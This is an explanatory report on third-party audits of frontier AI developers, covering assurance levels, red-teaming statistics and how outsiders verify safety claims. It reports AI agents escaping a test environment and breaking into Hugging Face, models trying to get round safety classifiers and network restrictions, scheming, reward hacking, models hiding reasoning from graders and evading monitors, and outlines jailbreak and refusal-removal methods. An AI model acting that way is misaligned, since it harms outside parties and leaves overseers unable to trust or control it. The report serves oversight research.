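# Third-party safety audits of frontier AI, compared with government pre-release testing

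## What counts as an audit, and how it differs from a test

In a third-party safety audit of frontier AI, outside experts use non-public information to check whether an AI company's claims about the safety of its most capable systems are true, and whether the company follows its own rules and outside standards. Pre-release testing began earlier. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test new models before launch, under voluntary agreements with the companies. Executives and journalists often use "audit", "evaluation" and "assessment" interchangeably. The distinction matters because a model can do well in a test even if the company that built it keeps poor records, switches off safeguards for some customers or leaves its computers open to thieves.

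*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest and most careful set of definitions so far, though it comes from advocates of such audits. Miles Brundage, the lead author, works at AVERI, a non-profit that promotes them, and several co-authors belong to organisations that already assess AI companies or might audit them.

### Models, promises and access

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best performance of its time. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability benchmarks, so a model can lose that status without changing. The developer is the company that trains such a model from scratch or considerably extends an existing one, for instance by training it further or giving it tools. A bank that only runs another company's model in its customer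 service is not a developer. During an audit, the developer is called the "auditee".

Training adjusts a model's weights, a very large set of numbers, and developers save them at intervals. Each saved version is called a checkpoint. Checkpoints matter to outside testers because the version they test may differ from the version that goes on sale. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that most third-party evaluations so far have tested checkpoints through an API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another.

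A safeguard is a technical measure or process that stops a model from being misused or acting harmfully, such as a filter that refuses dangerous requests or a rule about which employees may use a version without the filter. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) describes a developer's safety framework as a policy for keeping the risks of developing and deploying frontier AI at an acceptable level. Such frameworks usually contain "red lines", thresholds at which the developer promises to stop and make the system safe before continuing. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model to describe the tests and their results. System cards can give little detail about how the developer reached those results, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

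Access to a model comes in three grades. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers) or the logits (the raw scores behind each choice of word). White-box access includes everything, including the weights, architecture and training data. All three grades cover only the model, so an evaluator with white-box access may still not know who decided to launch it or on what evidence.

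### One claim under examination

Suppose a developer announces, "our model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, and our filter blocks attempts". This makes one claim about the model's capabilities and another about a safeguard. If the model cannot help, the filter adds little protection, so an examiner would want to know early on which claim the developer is relying on.

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of models, systems or the organisations that run them. The usual kind is a test, in which evaluators give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. For the pathogen claim, biologists might write several hundred questions about the steps at which beginners tend to fail, and grade the answers. A better design would give novices a harmless laboratory task, half of them with the model and half with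 an ordinary web search, and compare how far each group gets. The web-search group provides a baseline for measuring the help the model adds, or "uplift". Without that baseline, a model that recites a textbook looks dangerous even if a library would have helped as much. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises reports of adversarial testing for rarely including one.

Red-teaming is evaluation by people who try to make the system fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes it as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, often for inputs that produce unwanted behaviour. Here the red team would try to get past the filter, perhaps by rephrasing a forbidden question, splitting it into innocent-looking pieces, switching languages or posing as a vaccine researcher. If the claim "our filter blocks attempts" is taken literally, one success refutes it.

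A red team's result is harder to interpret when it finds nothing. Suppose the filter lets through one dangerous request in a hundred. The chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is then 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent, so a clean result is decent evidence against a leak of that size. If the filter lets through one request in a thousand, the same 300 attempts all fail about 74 per cent of the time, so a clean result is very weak evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to calculate the rate of harm below which *n* clean trials cannot supply the required evidence of safety. That rate falls as 1/*n*, so testers need roughly ten times as many trials to rule out failures that are ten times rarer. Above that rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure. All of this assumes that the trials are roughly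 independent, which 300 variations on one trick are not.

Testers have limited time as well as limited prompts. SecureBio, a non-profit that measures what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI to test the Astra model for five business days before its release. NPR reported that SecureBio narrowed the scope of its work and then got four days. According to the voluntary standard under which SecureBio disclosed this, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

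Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. "Our filter blocks attempts" is too loose to verify, so the verifier has to turn it into statements that somebody can check, for example that the filter ran on all traffic to the model from launch day, that the checkpoint behind the system card's results is the one on sale, and that the share of blocked requests in the card matches the company's logs. The evidence for such statements is in configuration records and log files, and prompting the model from outside will seldom produce it. A true statement can still be nearly worthless, because the filter may have run all year and been easy to get round. The pathogen claim therefore needs both evaluation and verification. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" to mean either one or a mixture of the two.

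In the same paper, an audit is a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give others assurance that stated information is accurate, that the organisation meets applicable standards, or both. In frontier AI auditing, the examiner must also be a third party and have deep and secure access to non-public information.

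For the pathogen claim, the auditor would run or review the tests, verify the statements about the filter, and then turn to the company:

- Who decided what "novice" means, and did anyone change the definition after seeing the results?
- Did the developer run five studies and report the two that looked good?
- Which customers and employees use the model without the filter, and who approved that?
- Could a thief copy the weights and run the model with no filter at all?

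Brundage and colleagues call judging the whole from one part an "abstraction error". One example would be judging a model safe because its filter works, even though anyone could steal the model.

An auditor also needs a standard to judge the company against, and the obvious first choice is the developer's own safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes passages from OpenAI's framework that provide for a "Safeguards Report". The report should list the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm, match each to safeguards, and detail how well those safeguards work, what risk remains and where the information is weak. If the pathogen claim came from a company with that rule, an auditor would ask for the report, check that it existed when the company decided to launch, and compare its description of the filter with the logs. A tester with black-box access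 would have no reason to see the report.

An audit ends in a report that gives the audit's scope, reasoning and conclusions, along with an AI Assurance Level, one of four proposed grades of how much confidence the conclusions deserve. The report should also state the conditions under which its conclusions hold. A finding about a filter may stop being valid when the developer retrains the model or replaces the filter, and Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically when that happens.

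An audit can, but need not, be followed by certification, in which a certifying body declares that a product or an organisation meets a standard. Buyers, insurers or courts can act on the certificate. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl describes and attacks a certification proposal from the non-profit Fathom. Under the proposal, the government would set safety standards and license private organisations to certify developers. Developers who opted in would gain partial protection from liability. To certify the pathogen claim, somebody would first have to decide how much help to a novice is too much.

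Other sources use the word "audit" more loosely. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 lists audits as one kind of evaluation and defines an audit as a formal review of an organisation's compliance with standards, policies and procedures, which does not include checking claims. Illinois's SB 315 of 2026 uses the word in a similar sense. It requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year for an independent audit of compliance, as Charnock and colleagues note. The industry prefers "third-party assessment". The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a body of leading developers, explicitly excluded auditing and regulatory compliance from its report on these assessments. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines them as evaluations of frontier models that confirm safety claims or add evidence for them, a definition that does not cover examining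 the company itself.

Even Brundage and colleagues use the term inconsistently. They write that frontier AI auditing as they define it does not exist yet, but they also count a review by METR among the first audits at the lowest assurance level. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had checked a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on the risk of sabotage by its AI. Most likely, they mean the full programme in the first case and its lowest level in the second. Someone who reads that a company "has been audited" therefore still has to find out what the auditor looked at and against which standard.

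### Who counts as a third party

A third party is neither the developer nor its customer. The developer has an obvious interest in a good result. A customer that has built its products on the model also stands to lose from a bad result, and even if it tests the model carefully, it does so for its own purposes and need not share what it finds.

Defining a third party as anyone who is neither the developer nor a customer admits some questionable cases. OpenAI and Anthropic have each assessed the other's models, and both fit the definition even though a rival has an interest in the result. In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. NPR found that Accenture already had a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools by large firms, and that neither company's press release addressed the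 possible conflict. Brundage and colleagues also require an auditor to be free from commercial and political influence, and it is doubtful that Accenture meets that standard.

State institutes are outsiders in the ordinary sense, because they neither build frontier models for sale nor test them as buyers, although other departments of the same governments do buy AI. The two most relevant here are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), originally the AI Safety Institute, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Both work by invitation, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) calls its agreements with them voluntary.

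A private auditor without legal powers would also need a company's invitation, so needing one does not stop the institutes' work from being an audit. Their work differs from an audit in what they agree to examine. CAISI has measured what OpenAI's models can do in fields such as cyber-attack and biology, and has attacked one of the company's products to find security holes. Brundage and colleagues class this sort of pre-release testing as the evaluation of systems. Some institutes have seen chains of thought and internal documents, which is more than most outsiders get, but this access does not make a test an audit unless the tester has also been asked whether the company kept its own rules.

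In the pathogen case, an institute could well test the filter, and OpenAI lists joint red-teaming of its safeguards against biological misuse among the results of these partnerships. The institute might get past the filter and tell the developer how. It would not normally check whether the people who approved the launch had read the Safeguards Report. A state body could make such checks, as inspectors of banks and nuclear plants do, but AISI and CAISI have mostly had a narrower role.

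### Timeline

- **2023:** Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes, the first in the world according to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*.
- **August 2024:** OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the American institute, to which OpenAI had already promised early access to its next model, as The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported.
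- **January 2026:** AVERI launched and published *Frontier AI Auditing* alongside, as Fortune (2026) reported, which gave a detailed form to an idea that researchers had been proposing for several years.
- **March 2026:** METR carried out the first on-site pilot, in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.
- **July 2026:** In the gravest of several incidents that summer, AI agents under test at OpenAI escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
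- **September 2026:** The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and by the end of the month six technology companies had promised in a White House accord to work with an external auditor or evaluator.
- **November 2026:** OpenAI named four organisations as its "embedded assessors", on terms that many safety researchers thought far narrower than the pledge, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

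## Which safety claims an outsider can verify

Developers make six kinds of safety claims, and an outsider can verify some far more conclusively than others. A developer may claim that its model cannot do certain dangerous things, that its safeguards work, that it followed its stated process, that its weights and data are secure, that the model it tested is the one it sells, or that something worrying is absent, such as a hidden aim in the model or an undisclosed training run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has examples of most of these. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in it in-house, so an outsider would have many results to check.

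### What the model can do

Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 does not cross CB-2, a threshold in the company's safety framework. A model crosses CB-2 if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon.

The direct test would be to give such a team the model and see whether it produces a weapon, but nobody is going to do that, so developers use proxies. Anthropic's automated tests for CB-2 include designing RNA sequences and predicting whether altered versions of a virus's protein shell will still package its genetic material. Anthropic found that Opus 5 did about as well on its automated chemical and biological tests as Claude Mythos 5, another of its models, and slightly better on some. It still judged Mythos 5 the stronger model in this field because of additional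 evidence. Its conclusion about Opus 5 relies on that judgement, so an auditor would want to spend most of the time on the additional evidence.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions behind such evaluations and argues that developers cannot yet justify many of them well. In the CB-2 case, Anthropic has to assume that it has thought of all the important ways a model could help, that skill at the proxy tasks predicts skill at the real tasks, and that its testers brought out the model's full ability. An outsider can test the last assumption by trying to get more out of the model with better prompts, more tools or further training. A clear success would refute the company's claim, while repeated failures would support it, though someone could still find a better method later.

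A model passes the lower threshold, CB-1, if it significantly helps people with basic technical training make weapons that already exist. Anthropic admits that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold, and it treats Opus 5 as if it does. This cautious assumption changes what an auditor has to check, because Anthropic's case for releasing the model then depends on the safeguards.

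### Whether the safeguards hold

Anthropic uses several safeguards against CB-1 risks, including classifiers that screen conversations in real time, controls on who may use the model without those classifiers, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and a rapid response to jailbreaks (prompts that get past a safeguard). It also has security controls against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic believes these measures make the risk of catastrophe "low but still not negligible".

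An auditor could confirm from configuration records and logs that the classifiers were running and see who had exemptions. Measuring how often the classifiers fail requires attack testing. If none of *n* independent attempts gets through, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, or about 1 per cent for the 300 attempts on the pathogen filter.

Three hundred clean trials cannot rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent, which at a million uses a day means 10,000 failures a day. After *n* clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, so testers would need about 300,000 clean trials to lower the bound to ten failures a day. If failures can happen only when somebody asks for dangerous help, and one use in a thousand is such a request, 300 clean trials are enough to reach the same bound. Whether ten failures a day is tolerable depends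 on what people are asking for.

All this assumes independent trials, which real use does not provide. The testers' 300 prompts may be variations on ten ideas, each of which either always works or never does. In that case they effectively have ten trials, and the upper bound is about 26 per cent. Attackers do not choose their prompts at random either. They read each other's work, change what failed and repeat what succeeded, so a jailbreak posted in the morning can cause thousands of failures by the evening. They may also work up to a dangerous request over several turns. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic itself argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations.

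Outsiders can more reliably verify claims that compare models with each other. Gray Swan (2026), a company that also runs private evaluations for AI developers, launched a public tracker in December with 17 benchmarks of safety risks. One of them measures reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives the rate as 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Most objections to the method could not account for a gap that large. But the test had only 25 scenarios, and repeated runs of one scenario are not independent, so a gap of one or two percentage points would mean little.

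### Whether the company followed its process

Anthropic describes a general procedure for deciding whether a model crosses a threshold. It tests several snapshots during training and bases its final decision on the version it intends to release and the trend across earlier snapshots. To check this, an auditor would ask for the dated results for each snapshot and the record of the decision, and would talk to the people who made it. The dates would show whether those people had the results before they decided.

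An auditor rarely has time to read everything, so sampling matters. Suppose a developer holds 200 internal test records and ten of them are wrong. The auditor draws 30 at random, which leaves 170 unread. The sample misses every wrong record only if all ten are among those 170, and the chance of that is

(170/200) × (169/199) × … × (161/191) ≈ 0.19.

The auditor therefore has about an 81 per cent chance of catching at least one wrong record. Reading 51 records would raise this to 95 per cent. If only one record were wrong, an auditor who read 30 would have just a 15 per cent chance of catching it. These figures hold only if the auditor can recognise a wrong record on sight and the auditor, not the developer, chooses the sample.

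Checking a random sample of training episodes can reveal a process failure. Developers often train models by having a grader, usually another program, score their attempts at a task. If the grader can see the chain of thought, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well and leaves out what it is really doing, which makes the chain of thought less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how Anthropic accidentally let graders see the chain of thought in about 8 per cent of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, estimated that someone who knew what to look for would probably have caught the fault by checking 100 random samples. This is plausible because, with a fault in 8 per cent of episodes,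 the chance of 100 independent samples all missing it is about 1 in 4,000.

An earlier error of the same kind affected fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples in the training of Claude Opus 4.6, so a random check of 100 samples would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of finding it. The error was concentrated near the end of training, where it could still have influenced the model's behaviour, so Redwood Research suggests checking the most influential parts of training most closely. It also suggests using a program that changes only the chain of thought in an episode and tests whether the score changes.

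OpenAI made a similar mistake, discovered it by scanning its past training runs and published an analysis of the damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI that the harm was probably slight. OpenAI found that graders gave much the same scores whether or not they saw the reasoning. It also found that a measure of how much the chain of thought reveals stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The reviewer thought this removed about 80 per cent of the extra worry, because a large effect would have shown up.

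A small effect might not have shown up in OpenAI's measurements. Suppose the model mentioned power-seeking aims in one affected training episode in a thousand, and the grader marked down only those episodes. The model could have learned to stop mentioning its aims without shifting either measurement. Whether such light pressure would be enough depends partly on the total amount of training, which OpenAI left out as commercially sensitive. An auditor could have asked for the figure. Without it, the reviewer's verdict depended on how much to trust OpenAI. The reviewer found the analysis very reasonable if OpenAI got the benefit of the doubt on what it had omitted, but "absolutely not convincing" if it was assumed to have chosen its evidence to persuade. Outsiders can use records to confirm that graders saw the model's reasoning, but not to determine what the model learned as a result.

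### How well weights and data are secured

Anthropic includes "security controls against model weight theft" among its protections for Opus 5, and its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 describes notable controls of this kind. An auditor can check which accounts are able to copy the weights, how much data can leave the network unnoticed, and how the company responded to past break-ins. The same questions apply to customers' data. Security firms were answering these ordinary computer security questions for other industries long before frontier models became a concern.

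An auditor can also bring in penetration testers, who try to break in with the owner's permission. Brundage and colleagues consider this a better test of security than a fixed checklist, because testers look for failures that nobody anticipated and combine small weaknesses. A successful break-in disproves the company's claim, but a failed attempt shows only that the company resisted that team for the length of the contract. It could still be vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service, which may have better people and more patience.

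An auditor also can't easily rule out a theft that nobody noticed. Brundage and colleagues cite thefts of research secrets, by outsiders or insiders, from at least two frontier AI companies. They think there are probably many more, given what people know about these companies' security and how hard it is to keep out a skilled attacker.

### Whether the tested model is the one on sale

Anthropic states that all the evaluations of Opus 5 in the system card used the final snapshot of the model with its safeguards in place, unless specified otherwise. An auditor who has the weights could check the snapshot quickly by computing a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if even one number in the file does. Matching fingerprints would confirm that the evaluations used the final snapshot. Different fingerprints would need an explanation, which could be innocent, since developers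 sometimes compress a model to make it cheaper to run.

Brundage and colleagues propose "statistical model signatures" for auditors who do not have the weights. An auditor might, for example, send the same prompts many times to both the tested model and the public one, and compare how often each answer comes back. Too large a difference would suggest that they are not the same model. A close match is weaker evidence than a fingerprint, because two slightly different versions could give very similar answers.

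Safeguards are harder to verify, because the same model can behave differently depending on how a customer accesses it. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, the company's chat site, than through the API without a system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's first message). The site's system prompt contains safety instructions. A business that builds on the API without them gets the weaker behaviour.

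A match on launch day can also go out of date. UK AISI recommends retesting a system after significant changes, such as adding web search, fine-tuning the model for a particular field or letting it take in longer texts. An auditor can confirm that a developer has a rule for retesting after such changes, but not that the developer will follow it in the future.

### Claims that something is absent

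Anthropic monitored Opus 5's work while its own staff used the model. The company reports that it found no sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), malicious actions or evasion of oversight. It did find attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, to gain illegitimate access to a service. These occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal.

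An auditor with the logs could repeat the count. To estimate how many incidents the monitor missed, the auditor would need to plant known incidents and see how many the monitor flags. If it flags 80 out of 100, the true number of incidents is probably about a quarter higher than the reported number, provided that the planted incidents resemble the real ones. This correction doesn't help when the reported number is zero, as with sandbagging, because increasing zero by a quarter still gives zero. Kumari mentions that OpenAI has tested its own monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by advanced agents to evade or disable the monitors.

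The hardest safety claim for an outsider to verify is that a model has no hidden aim. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 does not pose a significant risk of sabotage and called the overall risk "very low but not negligible". Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) explains why testing only the finished model may not be enough to support such a claim. Its concern is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend while concealing its intentions or abilities. A scheming model escapes detection in its final version if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure for anyone to predict what it would do in other circumstances. But an earlier checkpoint may have been worse at choosing when to misbehave, or its reasoning may have been easier to understand.

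Apollo Research wants outsiders to test intermediate checkpoints and to inspect the data, tasks and rewards that shaped the model. It also wants them to review what the developer saw during training and how the developer responded. A developer who finds alarming reasoning may retrain the model on examples of nicer-looking reasoning. Each round of retraining may be sensible, but enough rounds may teach the model to look harmless. An outsider would then need the history of the retraining to suspect anything, because the final model would pass its tests.

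Apollo intends to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in the argument. It thinks scheming is likely to be easier to detect during training, but it is far from sure and accepts that a schemer might never be visible at any stage. OpenAI has since agreed to let Apollo try, and will give it selected models, training data, flagged behaviours and records of its own interventions, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

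Checking for undisclosed training runs became a practical question in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow the improvement of their models and proposed that outside evaluators verify the slowdown (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). An auditor could list the company's computer chips and compare their total working time with the jobs in its records. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, a 5 per cent gap would leave the equivalent of 5,000 chips' working time unexplained. Brundage and colleagues point out that such a gap could mean either that the company has lost track of its own activities or that it is misleading the auditor. Even if the figures match, the company may have rented chips elsewhere and left them off the list, so an auditor would also want figures from the suppliers.

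### How a correct finding can mislead

Even when an auditor gets a claim right, readers may draw the wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this kind of abstraction error arises.

"Portfolio blindness" occurs when an auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved model while a riskier one runs elsewhere. Developers also have research models, partner previews, customer-specific versions, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in one of OpenAI's internal tests. An auditor who examined only OpenAI's public products could have assessed them all correctly and still missed those agents.

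"Configuration drift" happens when the settings around a model change while the model stays the same. The developer may relax a filter, add a tool or send some users' requests to a different model, perhaps only at certain times of day. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same cyber safeguards as Claude Fable 5, except that it allowed users at all access levels to look for weaknesses in source code. It disclosed and explained that decision. A developer could make a similar change to a product already on sale, and an auditor's finding about the old filter would then describe a version that customers no longer use.

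An AI system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe on its own. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat, yet help with the same project when a program breaks the work into small steps and gives the model tools to carry them out. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when the model alone looks alarming. Auditors who test each part separately may therefore overestimate or underestimate the system's risk.

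The remaining error, "boundary mismatch", comes from judging a company's security by the part that faces customers. The API may have strict logins, usage limits and good monitoring while the weights are poorly protected, as in the earlier example of a model that anyone could steal even though its filter worked.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should judge the company as a whole and state what they assume when they generalise from one part to the rest. The reasoning is sound, but this approach is expensive and, as they concede, hard to achieve in practice. Auditors who do a narrower audit should at least name the models, settings and systems that nobody examined.

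### Is the science good enough for an audit opinion?

A more basic objection is that nobody can measure AI behaviour well enough for an auditor to vouch for it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in September 2026 that it is very hard to make sure test results mean much outside the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, said that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Each step from a model to a whole system to several agents working together adds sources of variation. Some models also recognise when they are being tested, and OpenAI notes that this awareness has already influenced the results of some evaluations.

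This objection is strong against an auditor's opinion on what a model can do, how well its safeguards will hold or whether it has hidden aims, but much weaker against opinions on process, security or whether two models are the same. An auditor doesn't have to predict a model's behavior to check whether the tests came before the launch decision, whether an employee can copy the weights or whether two files match. The chain-of-thought accidents support this point. Redwood Research guessed that a few hours' work should have been enough to notice the larger fault in Anthropic's training, and that work would not have required a better science of evaluation.

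Verifying that a developer followed its own process has limited value, because people care about the process mainly for its effect on the model. A company can fully comply with a weak safety framework, and an auditor who certifies this tells the public very little about the danger. Verifying security claims is more useful, because the theft of a dangerous model is harmful even if no one can predict exactly how the thief will use it.

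The critics also see some value in evaluation. Mallen told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current AIs do not game their tasks for the sake of some very long-term goal, which is itself a claim that something is absent. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, said it is hard to know at any given time whether evaluations are sufficient, but counted their results among the best evidence on the safety of models. An auditor can therefore give a limited opinion on behaviour, stating what the tests covered, what failure rates they rule out and how well the developer's evidence supports its conclusion. Redwood did roughly this in its review of OpenAI's analysis, and gave rough numbers for its doubts.

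Legislators have also taken on claims that are harder to verify. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach behind California's frontier AI law, SB 53. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies verify their claims about the risks and about how well their practices work. Records are mostly enough to show that a practice exists, but checking whether it works involves all the difficulties of measuring behaviour.

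Auditors also need someone to explain the records. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people.

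## How much access an audit needs, and how much confidence it gives

An auditor might ask for access to staff, old checkpoints, log files, the weights and the minutes of meetings, among many other things, and few developers would willingly provide all of it. The more of the evidence the auditor has checked directly, the more confidence the audit's conclusion deserves. Brundage and colleagues built their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) on that idea.

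### The four assurance levels

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Rough cost | Readiness as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, plus chains of thought and logits; a switch for the safety classifiers; written statements from the company | The auditor's own capability tests; limited red-teaming; interviews about the company's structure | $300,000–600,000 | Achievable |
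| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; records of computing use, incidents and decisions; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests; longer red-teaming; looking for sandbagging; comparing the audited model with the one on sale | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | Continuous automated monitoring; reviewing major decisions as they happen; research on the models' internals | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
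| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; full access for several independent teams; inspections at short notice | Checking hardware, even destroying sample chips to look for tampering; bounties for whistleblowers; attacks on the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs loose estimates with very high uncertainty. They assumed that significant investment would begin soon when they set dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4.

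At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. Such an audit can find a model that writes working attack code, or a safety policy with no supporting documents. It would miss an undisclosed training run, or a skill that appears only with expert prompting. One sample conclusion in *Frontier AI Auditing* is that a three-week evaluation through the API found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyber-attacks. The wording is suitably modest, and Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions would not call this an audit.

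An auditor at AAL-2 relies mainly on evidence gathered directly, which could expose a company that ran five studies on its pathogen claim and reported only the two that looked good. The auditor still has to assume that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. At AAL-3, deception would require defeating the monitoring or collusion among several parties. AAL-4 is meant for cases in which such deception is a serious possibility, such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat if it could.

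The levels are based on how the auditor worked, and their definitions contain no error rates, so nobody can yet say how much more often an AAL-2 conclusion is right than an AAL-1 conclusion. A skilled team with three weeks and API access might well learn more than a weak team with six months and free access to the company's offices.

Researchers also use the labels for access inconsistently. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as black-box access even though it includes logits, which other researchers treat as grey-box. Readers of an audit report should therefore look for a list of what the auditor could see rather than rely on the label.

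### Has any audit reached AAL-2?

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought it feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. No auditor seems to have announced an AAL-2 audit by December 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage mentioned plans for pilot audits, but AVERI does not appear to have published any results from them.

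METR has probably come closest to an AAL-2 audit. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. An AAL-1 audit of one public product would not cover this internal use. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the published version omitted nothing important to its conclusions about any of the four companies. But the assessment covered four weeks and one family of risks, whereas AAL-2 calls for months of work and a broader look at company practices. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, dated August to October 2026, which is closer to the length AAL-2 calls for.

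OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 come closer in access. According to ITPro, the four outside organisations can receive checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, internal documents and conversations with engineers, depending on what each evaluation needs. As described, this access matches much of AAL-2 and exceeds it in places. But each organisation has a narrow assignment. Transluce, for instance, looks for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave after training. A critic quoted by NPR said that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. AAL-3 requires continuous access to relevant messages of that kind. Most elements of AAL-2 now exist somewhere, but no one seems to have combined them in one audit of a whole company.

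### The case against testing only from outside

The argument for deeper access predates the assurance levels. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) set it out at a time when, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had worked almost entirely with black-box access. The basic objection is that a model can receive too many different inputs for anyone to try them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter and tend to miss failures that only an unusual input triggers. They also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them without fixing the underlying fault.

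White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. An auditor with the weights can calculate a gradient, which shows how each small change to an input would move the output towards or away from a failure, and use it to search for an input that causes one. A black-box tester has to try changes and see what happens. Casper and colleagues mention that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a gradient-guided attack on a model with public weights and then using the same input on the proprietary one. Outsiders can therefore get some of the benefit of white-box methods without special access.

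The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this often hides an ability without removing it. Researchers have undone this refusal training by fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who tries this learns what a thief could do with stolen weights, which questioning the model would not reveal.

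Access to a model's internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter the user's views. A black-box tester can collect conversations in which the answers do not change with the user's politics. A white-box tester can also train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a conversation. If the classifier fails, the model probably lacks the information it would need to tailor its answers to the user's politics. This is stronger evidence than a collection of conversations, though the model might hold the information in a form that the classifier misses.

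Casper and colleagues use "outside-the-box access" to mean access to everything except the model itself, including code, documents, training data and internal test results. Researchers with access to training data have found hateful and child-abuse material that earlier users had overlooked in widely used datasets. They could search the data directly, whereas someone with only the finished model would have had to guess what the data contained from the model's answers.

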